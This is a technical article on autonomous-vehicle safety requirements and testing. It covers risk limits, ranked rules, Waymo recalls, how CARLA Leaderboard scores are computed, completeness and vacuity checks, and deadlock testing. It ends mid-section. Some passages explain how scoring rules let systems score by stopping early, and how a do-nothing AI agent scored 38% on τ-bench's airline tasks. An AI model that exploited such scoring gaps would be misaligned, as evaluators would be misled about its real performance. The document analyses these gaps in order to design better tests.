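The limit has to suit the size of the fleet. A fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day, each exactly at the limit, will injure someone every ten days on average. The unit also matters, because a limit per trip allows as much risk on a two-kilometre trip as on a forty-kilometre one, and a limit per hour allows a slow car more risk than a fast one over the same distance.

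A planner that only has to stay below the risk limit may also accept much more risk for a small gain. Suppose one route takes 29 minutes with a nine in ten million risk of injury, and another takes 30 minutes with a risk of one in ten million. If both are below the limit, the planner picks the faster route and accepts nine times the risk to save a minute. Developers can prevent this by putting a price on risk below the limit. If they value avoiding an injury at £2 million and a passenger's minute at 20p, the extra risk costs £1.60 and the minute saved is worth 20p, so the planner takes the slower route.

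A risk limit can also bring back the standstill. Suppose the route has 100 junctions and the developers divide the limit equally among them, which gives each junction a limit of one in a hundred million. In heavy traffic, there may never be a gap that safe. The car then waits forever, like a robot that rejects every path through a crowd. The car still needs a deadline and a fallback, such as another route.

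### Ranked rules with thresholds

A risk limit covers one kind of harm, but a car has many rules and may have to break one of them. The car stuck behind the parked lorry, for example, has to cross the solid centre line, pass within a metre of the lorry or miss its deadline. A plain list of requirements doesn't help it choose, because every option breaks at least one of them.

A *rulebook* ranks the rules and measures how badly each possible path violates each one. *Minimum-violation planning* looks for the path that violates the rules least, starting with the most important rule and using each lower rule only to break ties on the rules above it. Developers can leave two rules unranked against each other. If one path is better on the first of those rules and worse on the second, the planner needs another way to choose.

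Suppose the lorry will stay for 20 minutes. The columns below run from the most important rule to the least important.

| Option | Risk of collision | Shortfall in one-metre clearance | Delay beyond two minutes | Time across the solid line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the lorry to leave | 0 | 0 | 18 minutes | 0 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 4 in 10 million | 0.6 m | 0 | 0 |
| Wait two minutes, then cross the line | 2 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 4 seconds |

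If any collision risk counts as breaking the first rule, the car waits whatever the order of the other three, as it would under strict priority. With a threshold of one in a million, all three options tie on the first rule. The clearance rule then eliminates squeezing past and the delay rule eliminates waiting, so the car crosses the line after two minutes. The two-minute threshold also gives the lorry a chance to leave before the car breaks any rule.

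The order of the rules matters as much as their thresholds. If developers rank staying behind the solid line above avoiding delay, the car waits behind the lorry for 20 minutes, or all night if the lorry's driver has gone home. A mission requirement ranked last has no effect whenever the car can stand still without breaking a higher rule. Developers should therefore decide which rules the car may break to make progress, and by how much.

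They can also rank moving too high. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses still had their lights flashing or their stop arms out. According to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, the software included features to avoid impeding priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. After a car stopped for a school bus, the software could determine that the car might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and move it out of the way.

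Those features had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. It appeared after an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The cars then began to classify themselves as obstructing a bus when they had correctly stopped for it. So a bad ranking can stay hidden until a change elsewhere in the software brings two rules into conflict.

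The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it changed the software so that staying stopped for the bus took priority over getting out of the way. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

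A rule against obstructing others helps prevent standstills, so developers should keep it. But they need to list the situations in which the car must stay put even if it is in somebody's way.

### Counting the harm done by a stationary car

Both repairs so far leave the parked car's risk at zero. That may be fair at the kerb but not in a traffic lane, where another driver could hit the car or an ambulance could get stuck behind it.

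Suppose a car has stopped in a lane, and each minute it stays there adds a one in 20 million chance that someone will be injured in a crash with it. Driving on to the next lay-by carries a one-off injury risk of one in five million. After four minutes, the risk of having stayed equals the risk of moving. If the wait is likely to be longer than that, moving is safer, and even a planner that gives safety strict priority over the mission will move.

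The answer depends on whose harm the developers count. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance each minute that an ambulance needs the lane, and a one in 100 chance that the delay injures the patient. That adds a risk of one in a million per minute, 20 times the risk of a crash. The car should then leave after about 11 seconds. These numbers are invented, but developers have to estimate the real ones for each kind of road, because the risk of stopping on a quiet street is very different from the risk of stopping outside a hospital.

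This repair doesn't help when the car is standing somewhere harmless. A taxi in its depot poses almost no risk, so if safety has strict priority over the mission, it never leaves. The developers could argue that the passenger will otherwise drive, perhaps less safely than the taxi, but they would then have to predict what passengers do when no taxi comes. A safety assessor may also reasonably hold them responsible only for the taxi.

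A workable policy probably uses all three repairs. It counts the harm of standing still as well as the harm of moving, chooses actions by how well they serve the mission when the total risk is below a limit, and ranks specific rules to resolve conflicts between them.

### Putting safety and progress into one score

Testers face the same conflict when they compare systems. The simplest solution is a score that requires both safety and mission completion. Bansal and colleagues use an index that equals 1 if the car meets a reach-avoid requirement within a set time and 0 otherwise, so a parked car gets 0 because it never reaches its goal.

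A car that crashes scores 0, the same as a car that arrives a minute late, so a planner that maximises the expected index can choose dangerous driving. Suppose a car is running late. If it drives normally, it has a 10% chance of arriving on time and almost no chance of crashing. If it drives fast, it has a 60% chance of arriving on time and a 5% chance of crashing. The planner would choose to drive fast, because that gives an expected index of 0.6 instead of 0.1.

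The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software in the CARLA simulator, gives partial credit instead. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the driving score for a route as

driving score = *R* × *P*, where *P* = 1 / (1 + Σ *cⱼnⱼ*).

*R* is the percentage of the route that the car completes. *P* is the infraction penalty, in which *nⱼ* is the number of infractions of type *j* and *cⱼ* is the coefficient for that type:

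| Infraction | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.0 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.7 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.6 |
| Running a red light | 0.4 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.4 |
| Taking over four minutes to get past a blocking scenario | 0.4 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 |
| Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic | Up to 0.4 for each quarter of the route |

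If the car does nothing for 180 simulated seconds, the simulator classes it as blocked and ends the route. The car keeps the points it has earned so far. The final result is the average over all routes.

Here is how five cars would score on one route. All of them except the crawling car keep up with traffic while moving.

| Car | *R* | Sum of penalties | *P* | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
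| Never leaves the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stops halfway, no infractions | 50 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Finishes after hitting two vehicles | 100 | 1.4 | 0.42 | 41.7 |
| Finishes after hitting one pedestrian | 100 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Crawls the whole way and hits nothing | 100 | Up to 1.6 | 0.38 or more | 38.5 or more |

The parked car scores zero, as it should. But the car that stops halfway scores 50, the same as the car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route. A third system could also average 50 by completing half its routes perfectly and never starting the others. The crawling car can score lower than the car that hits two vehicles.

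The formula also ignores where a car stops, so it omits the harm a stationary car does in the middle of a junction. It has no penalty for being blocked, and a car that halts there loses credit only for the distance it has left to drive, just as it would if it had pulled over.

The combined score is still a reasonable way to rank entries in a competition, and the organisers also publish route completion and each type of infraction separately. But a buyer or assessor shouldn't accept a car because it scored 50, or even 80. It is safer to set a minimum for route completion and a maximum for each kind of collision, and use the combined score only to compare cars that meet those limits.

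### Stopping early to raise the score

Before March 2025, the CARLA Leaderboard multiplied the score by a factor below one for each infraction, so penalties built up exponentially while route completion rose only in proportion to distance. The organisers explain that participants realised they could score higher by ending a run partway than by trying to finish. Participants then competed to find the best moment to stop, which had little to do with driving well.

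The effect was strongest on long routes. Official routes in version 2.0 were 7 to 10 kilometres long and full of difficult situations, and early entries scored below 10 out of 100.

Suppose a car on a 10-kilometre route hits another vehicle in every kilometre. The table compares the current formula with one that multiplies the score by 0.6 for each collision.

| Distance driven before stopping | Score if each collision multiplies it by 0.6 | Score under the current formula |
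|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Under the multiplying formula, the car scores highest if it stops after two kilometres, with 12 times the score it would get for finishing. Under the current formula, driving farther always raises the score if infractions come at a steady rate. The score after completing a fraction *r* of the route is then 100*r* / (1 + *Kr*), where *K* is the penalty total for the full route.

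The organisers expected the change to end early stopping, but infractions don't always come at a steady rate. Suppose a car has driven 90% of a route without an infraction and only a dangerous junction remains. It scores 90 if it stops, 100 if it continues without a collision, and 58.8 if it continues and hits another vehicle. Stopping gives the higher expected score if the chance of a collision is more than about 24%.

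In that case stopping is also the better decision, because a one in four chance of a crash is too high to attempt the junction. The old formula was bad because it rewarded stopping even when the road ahead was no harder than the road behind. The new one rewards stopping mainly when there is good reason to expect trouble ahead. A tester should still check where runs end, because a cluster of clean stops just before difficult junctions may be a strategy for scoring well.

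The organisers kept the same routes and scenarios but warned against comparing scores from the two versions, because the new formula generally gives higher scores. Scores may therefore rise from 2024 to 2026 without any improvement in driving.

Some other benchmarks deal with the problem by using short routes with one difficult situation each and reporting the share of routes that a car finishes without an infraction. A car that stops before the difficulty fails the route, so it gains nothing by stopping early. But these success rates have the same weakness as the reach-avoid index, because a stop and a crash both count as one failure, so benchmarks also have to report the number of collisions.

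### Comparing leaderboard scores with critical tests

A penalty for a collision is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the car could have avoided it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) examines this question for InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. An end-to-end autopilot uses learned software for the whole task, from sensor data to driving commands, whereas a modular one has separate components for jobs such as perception and planning.

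The team tested all four autopilots on the CARLA Leaderboard and with *critical configuration testing*, which makes each test as difficult as possible while still allowing a safe way to drive. To build these tests, the team measured each car's braking distance and acceleration.

Suppose a car is 20 metres from a main road, and a vehicle on that road will reach the crossing point in six seconds. The car can wait safely if it can stop within 20 metres, and it can go safely if it can get across in five seconds and there is room on the far side. If it can do neither, the test is unfair and the method leaves it out. The tests concentrate on the point where a car must switch from caution to progress, such as when it decides whether to cross as a traffic light is about to change.

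All four autopilots had failures in these tests, including accidents, traffic violations, unplanned route changes and driving off the road. A safe response existed in every test, so the team could attribute each failure to the autopilot.

The Leaderboard results differed significantly from these. Li and colleagues found that the Leaderboard could not distinguish avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. If another vehicle cuts in and leaves no room to brake, the car loses as many points as it would for driving into the back of a stationary van. They also found that the Leaderboard missed hazards that appeared in the critical tests. The 2025 change of formula doesn't solve either problem, because it changed the arithmetic but not the scenarios.

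Counting unavoidable collisions also distorts the balance between safety and progress. A moving car meets more vehicles that cut in than a parked one does, so a score that counts every collision penalises driving. Excluding cases where a collision is unavoidable makes it easier to see whether a cautious car is avoiding real danger or just staying out of traffic.

Critical tests can also miss deadlocks, however. Li and colleagues count a driving policy as safe if it avoids collisions and obeys the traffic rules, so a car that can stop before the crossing point passes even if it never crosses. The team did find blockages in earlier tests of four modular autopilots, but anyone who adopts the method should add a deadline for crossing after the danger has passed.

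### Cars that should have stayed out

Cars can also fail by going where they should not, as happened on California's freeways in 2026. Developers who have just fixed a standstill may overlook this risk and treat every stop as a fault.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six Waymo cars pass ramp closure signs and enter freeway construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven Waymo cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
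| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving after updating its software |
| 5 November | Three Waymo cars enter a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A Waymo car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic in San Francisco |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways |
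| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) includes Waymo's explanation that, in the spring incidents, the cars either failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second problem is a conflict between two safety rules, not between safety and the mission. The report does not attribute the incidents to any change meant to make the cars drive more decisively. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight and slowed the car if it might be inside one.

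More cars entered closed lanes in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, besides the three on 9 November. The last three followed another software update on 6 November, meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

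The California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling their freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and citing repeated entries into zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, but it still allows the cars on ordinary streets. Waymo voluntarily suspended freeway driving in its other markets. The company said that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

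The November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had no permanent remedy for it by the end of the month. For now, the cars avoid these incidents by staying off freeways altogether. That is sensible while people work on those roads, but it narrows the operating domain, and a later claim of fewer incidents should mention the restriction.

The other recall concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November, Claims Journal reports. A rule such as "go when nobody is telling you to stop" would produce this kind of error, because the car can't distinguish a hidden officer from an absent one. The recall announcement doesn't say whether Waymo's software used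 such a rule.

Each test for progress therefore needs a paired test in which the system should stay where it is. The two scenes should be as similar as possible except for the fact that determines whether the system should stay.

| Situation | The car should stay | The car should go |
|---|---|---|
| School bus | The stop arm is out and traffic is building up behind | The arm is in, the lights are off and the road is clear |
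| Officer at a junction | The officer has signalled stop, and a lorry then hides the officer | The officer waves the car on |
| Cones on a freeway | The cones close an empty lane beside slow traffic | The cones stand on the shoulder and the lane is open |

The car should pass a pair only if it gets both scenes right. A car that always stays or always goes gets 50% if the tester scores the six scenes separately, but zero if the tester scores them in pairs.

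## Checking the requirement set for gaps before testing

Paired tests cover only situations that somebody has thought of, so developers should also look for missing requirements before building any tests, while requirements are still easy to add.

### What it means for a specification to be complete

Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, calls absolute completeness probably unattainable, and often unnecessary, because a specification that settled every detail of a system would have to be the system itself. The practical aim is to separate acceptable implementations from unacceptable ones in the respects that designers and customers care about.

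Jaffe and Leveson (1989), in *Completeness, Robustness, and Safety in Real-Time Software Requirements Specification*, ask whether the requirements distinguish the desired software from any undesired program that somebody might build. If two programs behave differently and both satisfy the requirements, the requirements are incomplete, although this may not matter if the difference is unimportant for the application. A working taxi and the parked car both satisfy the three rules about collisions, speed and red lights, and the difference between them matters to a passenger.

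Whether a specification is complete also depends on who is judging it and which design decisions have been made. Jaffe and Leveson point out that engineers may consider a specification incomplete without data recording, while the customer doesn't care. They also describe a processor that warns of a power failure at least 30 milliseconds before it shuts down. Once developers choose that processor, the specification needs to include a response to the warning. So developers have to repeat the completeness check after major design decisions. For a taxi, hiring remote operators is such a decision, because the car can then be left waiting for a reply.

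An incomplete list of requirements can be worse than having no list. Leveson cites experiments in which people given an incomplete description of a problem did worse than people given none, because they trusted the description to be complete. In one experiment that used diagrams of possible faults, even experts failed to use information missing from the diagram. A reviewer should therefore write down what the system has to do before reading the official requirements.

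### Criteria for inputs, waiting and paths

*Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, 1991) defined criteria for finding errors in a specification. The criteria are based on a state machine, which lists the states a controller can be in and the conditions under which it moves between them. There were 26 criteria at first, and Leveson had extended them to about 60 by 2000. Engineers used them as checklists for radar systems and the Japanese module of the space station, among other projects, and found them very useful but difficult to apply in that form.

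Suppose a taxi at a dark traffic signal enters the state "waiting for advice". A remote operator can reply "go", which sends it across the junction, or "turn back", which sends it along another route.

The first criterion is that every state must have a response to every possible input. In Jaffe and Leveson's example, a requirement that applies when an input is greater than 5 needs another requirement to cover inputs of 5 or less. If *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ are the conditions for leaving or staying in a state, then *C*₁ ∨ … ∨ *C*ₙ must always be true. The taxi's specification fails this check because it doesn't cover a garbled reply.

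The same input may need different responses in different states. Jaffe and Leveson mention an aircraft that was damaged while standing on the runway because its computer obeyed a test pilot's command to raise the landing gear. The taxi needs a rule for a "go" that arrives just as a cyclist rides in front of it.

Another criterion requires a response when no input arrives for a given time. The taxi's specification doesn't cover an operator who never replies, so it needs a time limit. But a rule to ask again after 60 seconds would satisfy this criterion, and the taxi could then keep asking every minute indefinitely.

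To find that loop, the analyst has to examine paths through several states. Leveson's path criteria cover whether the controller can reach each state, whether it can get to a safe state, and which behaviour repeats or can be reversed. The analyst should look for any cycle of states that never includes "junction cleared" or "parked out of the way", as in the search for livelock.

Many standstills happen because one requirement starts a behaviour and no other requirement ends it. In Jaffe and Leveson's example, a system that alerts an air traffic controller when an aircraft is too low probably also needs a requirement to report that the aircraft is back at a safe altitude. Likewise, a requirement to pull over for an ambulance should be paired with one to rejoin the traffic when the ambulance has passed.

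Reviewers should check start-up separately. Leveson writes that most accidents occur during start-up, shutdown or a change of operating mode. The specification should therefore cover the case where a taxi's computer restarts in the middle of a junction.

Software can check some of these criteria. Leveson's group had written a formal specification of TCAS II, a system that warns airliners of possible collisions, in a language based on state machines. Mats Heimdahl, who co-wrote the 1991 paper, worked with Leveson on a tool that searched this specification for situations in which no transition applied or two conflicting ones did. The tool found both kinds of error, but it also raised false alarms because it could treat related conditions, such as two thresholds for the same altitude, as independent.

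A parked car can satisfy all the criteria about inputs and waiting. Its specification needs only one state and one rule, which is to stay parked whatever input arrives and even if none does. This covers every input and every delay. Jaffe and Leveson acknowledge that a set of only two requirements can be logically complete.

They therefore separate *internal* completeness, which an analyst can check from the specification, from *external* completeness, which depends on what the system is for. For example, an analyst cannot tell whether an autopilot's specification is missing a throttle requirement without knowing whether the autopilot is meant to control the throttle. "Take the passenger to the station" also depends on the system's purpose, and it cannot be deduced from the rules about collisions, speed and red lights.

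### Connecting the specification to the world

Even a specification with a mission requirement can miss its purpose if it describes only what the computer does. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the environment outside the machine. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement that a programmer can implement without knowing anything more about the environment. Zave, who developed this framework with Jackson, adds domain knowledge, meaning facts about the environment that are true whatever the machine does.

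The three fit together in what Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach as the Zave–Jackson validation formula:

*D*, *S* ⊢ *R*.

In words, the domain assumptions *D* and the specification *S* must together imply the requirement *R*.

Suppose *R* is "the passenger can walk into the station by half past eight". *S* requires the car, by then, to have stopped within five metres of the point marked "station" on its map and unlocked its doors. *D* is the assumption that this point is beside an open entrance. Together, *D* and *S* imply *R*. If builders have closed the entrance, *D* is false, and the car can meet its specification even though the passenger can't get into the station in time. The developers can then require the car to check for closures, or they can exclude closed stations from its operating domain.

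The formula also fails if *S* contains only the three safety rules, because the parked car satisfies them and leaves the passenger at home even when every assumption in *D* is true.

The developers also have to check that *D* and *S* don't contradict each other, because any statement follows from a contradiction. If *D* includes the 90-second red light and *S* still counts the 60-second junction deadline from the car's arrival, no law-abiding car can satisfy both. The formula then holds for any requirement, even an impossible one.

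### Running a do-nothing baseline

The easiest way to look for a missing mission requirement is to put a deliberately inactive system through the same requirements and tests as the real one. For a car, this can be a controller that never issues a command. If the inactive system meets every requirement, none of them is an effective mission requirement.

A baseline system that never moves should pass some of the individual requirements, since "never collide" is meant to permit standing still. The developers should check that each task the system exists to perform has a requirement that the baseline fails.

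The developers should also repeat the check with systems that stop partway. A taxi has to collect a passenger, drive to the destination and let the passenger out. An inactive taxi might fail only the requirement "collect the passenger within ten minutes". If a taxi that collects the passenger and then freezes passes every requirement, nothing on the list requires it to drive the passenger anywhere.

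*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports the results of this check on τ-bench, which tests whether AI agents can serve customers while following a company's rules. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6.0% on the retail tasks.

The reason is that the oracle checks whether the database ends in the correct state and, for some tasks, whether the agent's replies contain a required text. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and deny the request if the ticket is non-refundable. The correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that ignores the customer also passes the database check.

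The developers could fix this task by also requiring the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer the decision. Until they do, an agent that scores 40% on the airline tasks may be little better than one that does nothing, so a report should give both agents' scores.

The baseline must also produce a trace. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi note in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* that an empty system can satisfy any *universal* property, meaning one that applies to every run. "On every run, the car reaches the station" is universal, and a system with no runs satisfies it. The same happens in testing if a simulator crashes before recording anything and the oracle reports "no failed runs". The oracle should therefore require a minimum number of completed recordings.

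### Five bad controllers

A do-nothing baseline finds only the crudest gaps. To find others, developers can invent controllers that nobody would want and check whether the requirements exclude them. Consider five:

- one stays parked
- one drives only when the road is empty
- one never moves again after its first tie with another car at a junction, as at the two-car crossing
- one crawls at 1 km/h
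- one reaches its destination and then blocks the traffic lane

All five satisfy the three safety rules. The developers now add requirements one at a time.

| Requirement added | Controller rejected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On an empty street, set off within two minutes of a request | Stays parked | It never sets off |
| On empty roads, reach a station 4 km away within 30 minutes | Crawls at 1 km/h | It needs four hours |
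| Meet the same deadline in traffic, on trips without a tie | Drives only on empty roads | It stops when other cars appear |
| After a tie, clear the junction within 60 seconds of the other car leaving | Never moves after a tie | It is still waiting |
| Leave the traffic lanes within two minutes of the passenger getting out | Blocks the lane | It stays where it stopped |

A sixth controller meets every requirement. It drives to the station on time, stops in the traffic lane and keeps the doors locked. The passenger never gets out, so the two-minute period in the last requirement never starts. The developers need to add a requirement that the doors unlock within ten seconds of arrival.

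Most of these gaps come from the conditions in the requirements. The first four controllers would have failed at once if the requirement had been "Reach the station within 30 minutes", with no mention of empty roads or ties. But a good car caught in a traffic jam would also fail it. Each exception that lets a good car pass can also let a bad one pass, so developers should invent at least one bad controller for every exception they write.

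They also need a good controller that passes the whole list. A contradictory list rejects every bad controller, but only because it rejects everything.

This method depends on the imagination of the people who invent the controllers, but a language model can suggest more controllers. To test its suggestions, the developers can delete a known requirement from a finished list and see whether the model proposes a controller that exploits the gap. If it does so for 14 of 20 deleted requirements, it has found 70% of these gaps. It may do worse on gaps the developers have never noticed, since those are probably harder to find.

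### Detecting requirements that pass without being tested

The locked car satisfied the last requirement *vacuously*, because the event that should have triggered it never happened. A car that never reaches a junction satisfies a junction deadline in the same way.

Software can detect this by changing part of a requirement and checking it again. Take the requirement

□(arrives → ◇[0, 60] cleared).

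Replacing the part after the arrow with "false" gives □(arrives → false), which holds only if the car never arrives. If the system satisfies both versions, its pass on the original was vacuous, because the deadline played no part in the result.

In ordinary testing, the oracle can count how often each requirement's trigger occurs. It can also report runs in which the trigger never occurs separately, as it does for runs with a broken assumption.

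Vacuous passes are common enough to be worth checking for. Ilan Beer and colleagues, who checked hardware designs at IBM, found that typically about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. That may not hold for driverless cars, where a vacuous pass can be harmless. For example, a rule about railway crossings will pass vacuously on every route without one.

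Chockler and colleagues describe related checks. One looks for requirements that every possible system satisfies, such as "if the car is stationary, its speed is zero". Such a requirement rules out no system, so whoever wrote it probably meant something else. The commercial tool FormalCheck also searches for conditions that never become true and variables that played no part in the verification.

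These checks usually need a system to examine. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* concerns an earlier stage, when developers have a specification but no design. They can already find some problems then. For example, suppose one requirement says that the car must move off within 20 seconds after the last child has left a school crossing, and another bans the car from streets with school crossings. A car that obeys the second requirement can never trigger the first, so the developers should find out which one they meant.

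Vacuity detection examines only the requirements that developers have written. It flagged the locked car because one requirement covered leaving the lane. If the developers had written nothing about what happens after arrival, it would not have flagged the problem.

### Breaking the system on purpose

To measure mutation coverage, developers start with a system that satisfies its requirements, make a small change to it and check the requirements again. If they all still hold, none of them depends on what changed.

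Chockler and colleagues distinguish between fixing a signal to on or off everywhere in the system and changing a signal in a single state. The table shows what both kinds of change might reveal about a taxi whose only requirements are the three safety rules and a 30-minute deadline for trips without a dark signal.

| Change to the taxi | Does a requirement fail? | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
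| Never brakes for obstacles | Yes, "never collide" | The requirements cover braking |
| Never enters any junction | Yes, the trip deadline | They cover junctions in general |
| Never enters a junction with a dark signal | No | A requirement for dark signals is missing |
| Never uses its indicators | No | A requirement for indicating is missing |
| Never turns on the reading light | No | Perhaps nothing, if nobody minds |
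| Loses one of its two brake circuits | No | The other circuit has taken over |

The second and third rows show why the kind of change matters. Disabling junction entry everywhere breaks the trip deadline, which could wrongly suggest that the requirements cover every junction, but disabling it only at dark signals reveals the gap.

Redundancy in the system can also explain why a change breaks no requirement. In the last row, the redundancy is deliberate, so the developers should disable both circuits together to test the braking requirement, and write a separate requirement that either circuit alone can stop the car.

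Chockler and colleagues insist that the changes should affect only what the system controls. Changing the colour of a traffic light would reveal nothing about the taxi's requirements, because the taxi must handle every colour.

The simplest algorithm rechecks every changed version separately. A controller with 200 states and ten output signals has 2,000 single-state changes, which would take about 33 hours at one minute each. Fixing each signal on and then off takes 20 checks. Chockler and colleagues offer a faster algorithm that reuses work shared between versions. According to *Attention-based Coverage Metrics*, researchers agree that mutation is an adequate way to judge how exhaustive a specification is, but industrial tools have only partly adopted it.

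Another method is to construct the most permissive system that the requirements allow and compare it with the real design. If the requirements contain only safety rules, the permissive system can ignore a passenger's request forever. The real taxi never does that, so the comparison exposes the missing mission requirement. But it also reports every other difference, including details of how the taxi changes lanes that nobody wants to specify. Chockler and colleagues consider the method too strict because a specification should be much more abstract than the system that implements it.

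Both methods depend on the existing design. If the developers have given the taxi no behaviour for floods, there is none to disable, so mutation won't reveal that the requirements also omit floods.

### Asking what happens if an action is missing

Hazard analysis starts from possible harm, so it can find requirements missing from both the list and the design. But analysts who think mainly about collisions tend to ask what happens if the car moves when it shouldn't, and may forget to ask what happens if it fails to move.

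System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis, makes that question routine. The analyst lists every command a controller can give and considers four ways in which each could be unsafe. Here is the result for the command "pull away":

| How the command could be unsafe | Example of a harmful situation | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | An ambulance is stuck behind the car in a single lane | Drive on to the nearest place to pull in |
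| The controller gives it | A child is in front of the car | Stay stopped until the path is clear |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car starts when the gap is already closing | Start at once or wait for the next gap |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car stops halfway across a junction | Enter only if the exit is clear, and then finish crossing |

The first and last rows both concern a stationary car, and neither standstill involves a collision.

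The method takes a lot of work for a large system. Ten commands, four kinds of error and 50 situations give 2,000 combinations. Analysts can begin with the situations where standing still is most dangerous, such as on a railway crossing or outside a fire station.

The results also depend on which losses the analysts agree to prevent. If they list only injuries, the analysis will produce no requirement for a taxi to leave its depot, because a taxi that stays there injures no one. In STPA, analysts can also list mission failures as losses, and then derive requirements from a passenger not arriving in the same way as from an injury.

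### Arguing for completeness in a safety case

An assessor will want to know why the developers believe their list of safety requirements is complete. The safety-case templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide the claim of completeness into three parts: the requirements cover the system's hazards, they cover safety policy and law, and they take account of other principles that could affect safety, such as privacy.

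The main evidence that the requirements cover the hazards is a matrix linking each known hazard to the requirements that address it. A hazard with no requirements is a gap. Qualified reviewers also have to justify why each hazard needs no further requirements, since the matrix shows only which ones exist. A second matrix records how the system complies with each law and standard. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that even full compliance may leave doubts, because in 2021 there were few standards for autonomous systems and little experience of using them.

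They also advise developers to look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. The car with locked doors is one, because it satisfies every requirement and is plainly unacceptable. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that it is false. For example, if nobody from the fire service attended the hazard workshop, the list of hazards may still be complete, but the workshop is weaker evidence that it is.

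These templates concern safety, so a developer would need to extend them to argue that a taxi's requirements are complete for its purpose. Bloomfield and colleagues note that another property, such as security, would need its own supporting claims. For the mission, the developer could add a third matrix that links every task the taxi should perform to a requirement that an inactive taxi fails.

Bloomfield and colleagues concede that nobody can claim completeness with absolute assurance except in trivial cases. These checks cannot find a hazard that no one has imagined, because it has no row in the matrix, no requirement that could pass vacuously and no behaviour to disable.

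Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, imagine a delivery robot that swerves off the road to avoid a pile-up. It plans to stop on the grass, but snow covers the grass and the robot skids towards a group of children. If nobody had identified snow as something the robot must handle, its developers could test every requirement and every part of its software without finding the problem. Testers and programmers may also share the same mistaken assumptions, so that the tests miss the faults those assumptions cause.

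Alexander and colleagues propose listing the elements of possible situations, such as terrain, weather, other road users and missions, and then combining them systematically. Because this is less direct than inventing tests one by one, analysts are less likely to repeat the designers' assumptions. Six kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather and four kinds of road user give 120 combinations, including some that nobody would have thought to write down. However, the combinations include snow only if somebody listed it as a kind of weather, so developers also have to add requirements after incidents in service.

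## Provoking and detecting deadlock in simulation

Even with a complete set of requirements, testers have to put the system into situations where it might deadlock. Random tests seldom do this, because a deadlock can depend on a second or two of timing. The two cars at the crossing got stuck only when the second arrived before the first had entered.

### Why a search for collisions misses deadlocks

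Most automated searches in driving simulators look for collisions. The program runs many scenarios, measures how close the car came to hitting something in each, then makes small changes to the most dangerous ones and runs them again. If two cars stop three metres apart and wait forever, the program ranks that run as less dangerous than one in which they pass at speed half a metre apart, so it discards the deadlock.

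Many tests put one self-driving car among scripted vehicles that follow fixed paths at fixed times. A scripted vehicle never waits for the tested car, so the two cannot form a circular wait. Replayed traffic has the same limitation. At the carmaker studied in *From Research to Practice*, many scenarios still came from driving logs that engineers could not fully modify.

DoppelTest (2023) avoids scripted traffic by letting the software under test drive several cars at once, but it guides its search with safety measures such as the distance between vehicles. When Cheng and colleagues used it on a driving system called Roach, it found slightly fewer deadlocks than a program that generated scenarios at random.

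### How STCLocker searches for deadlocks

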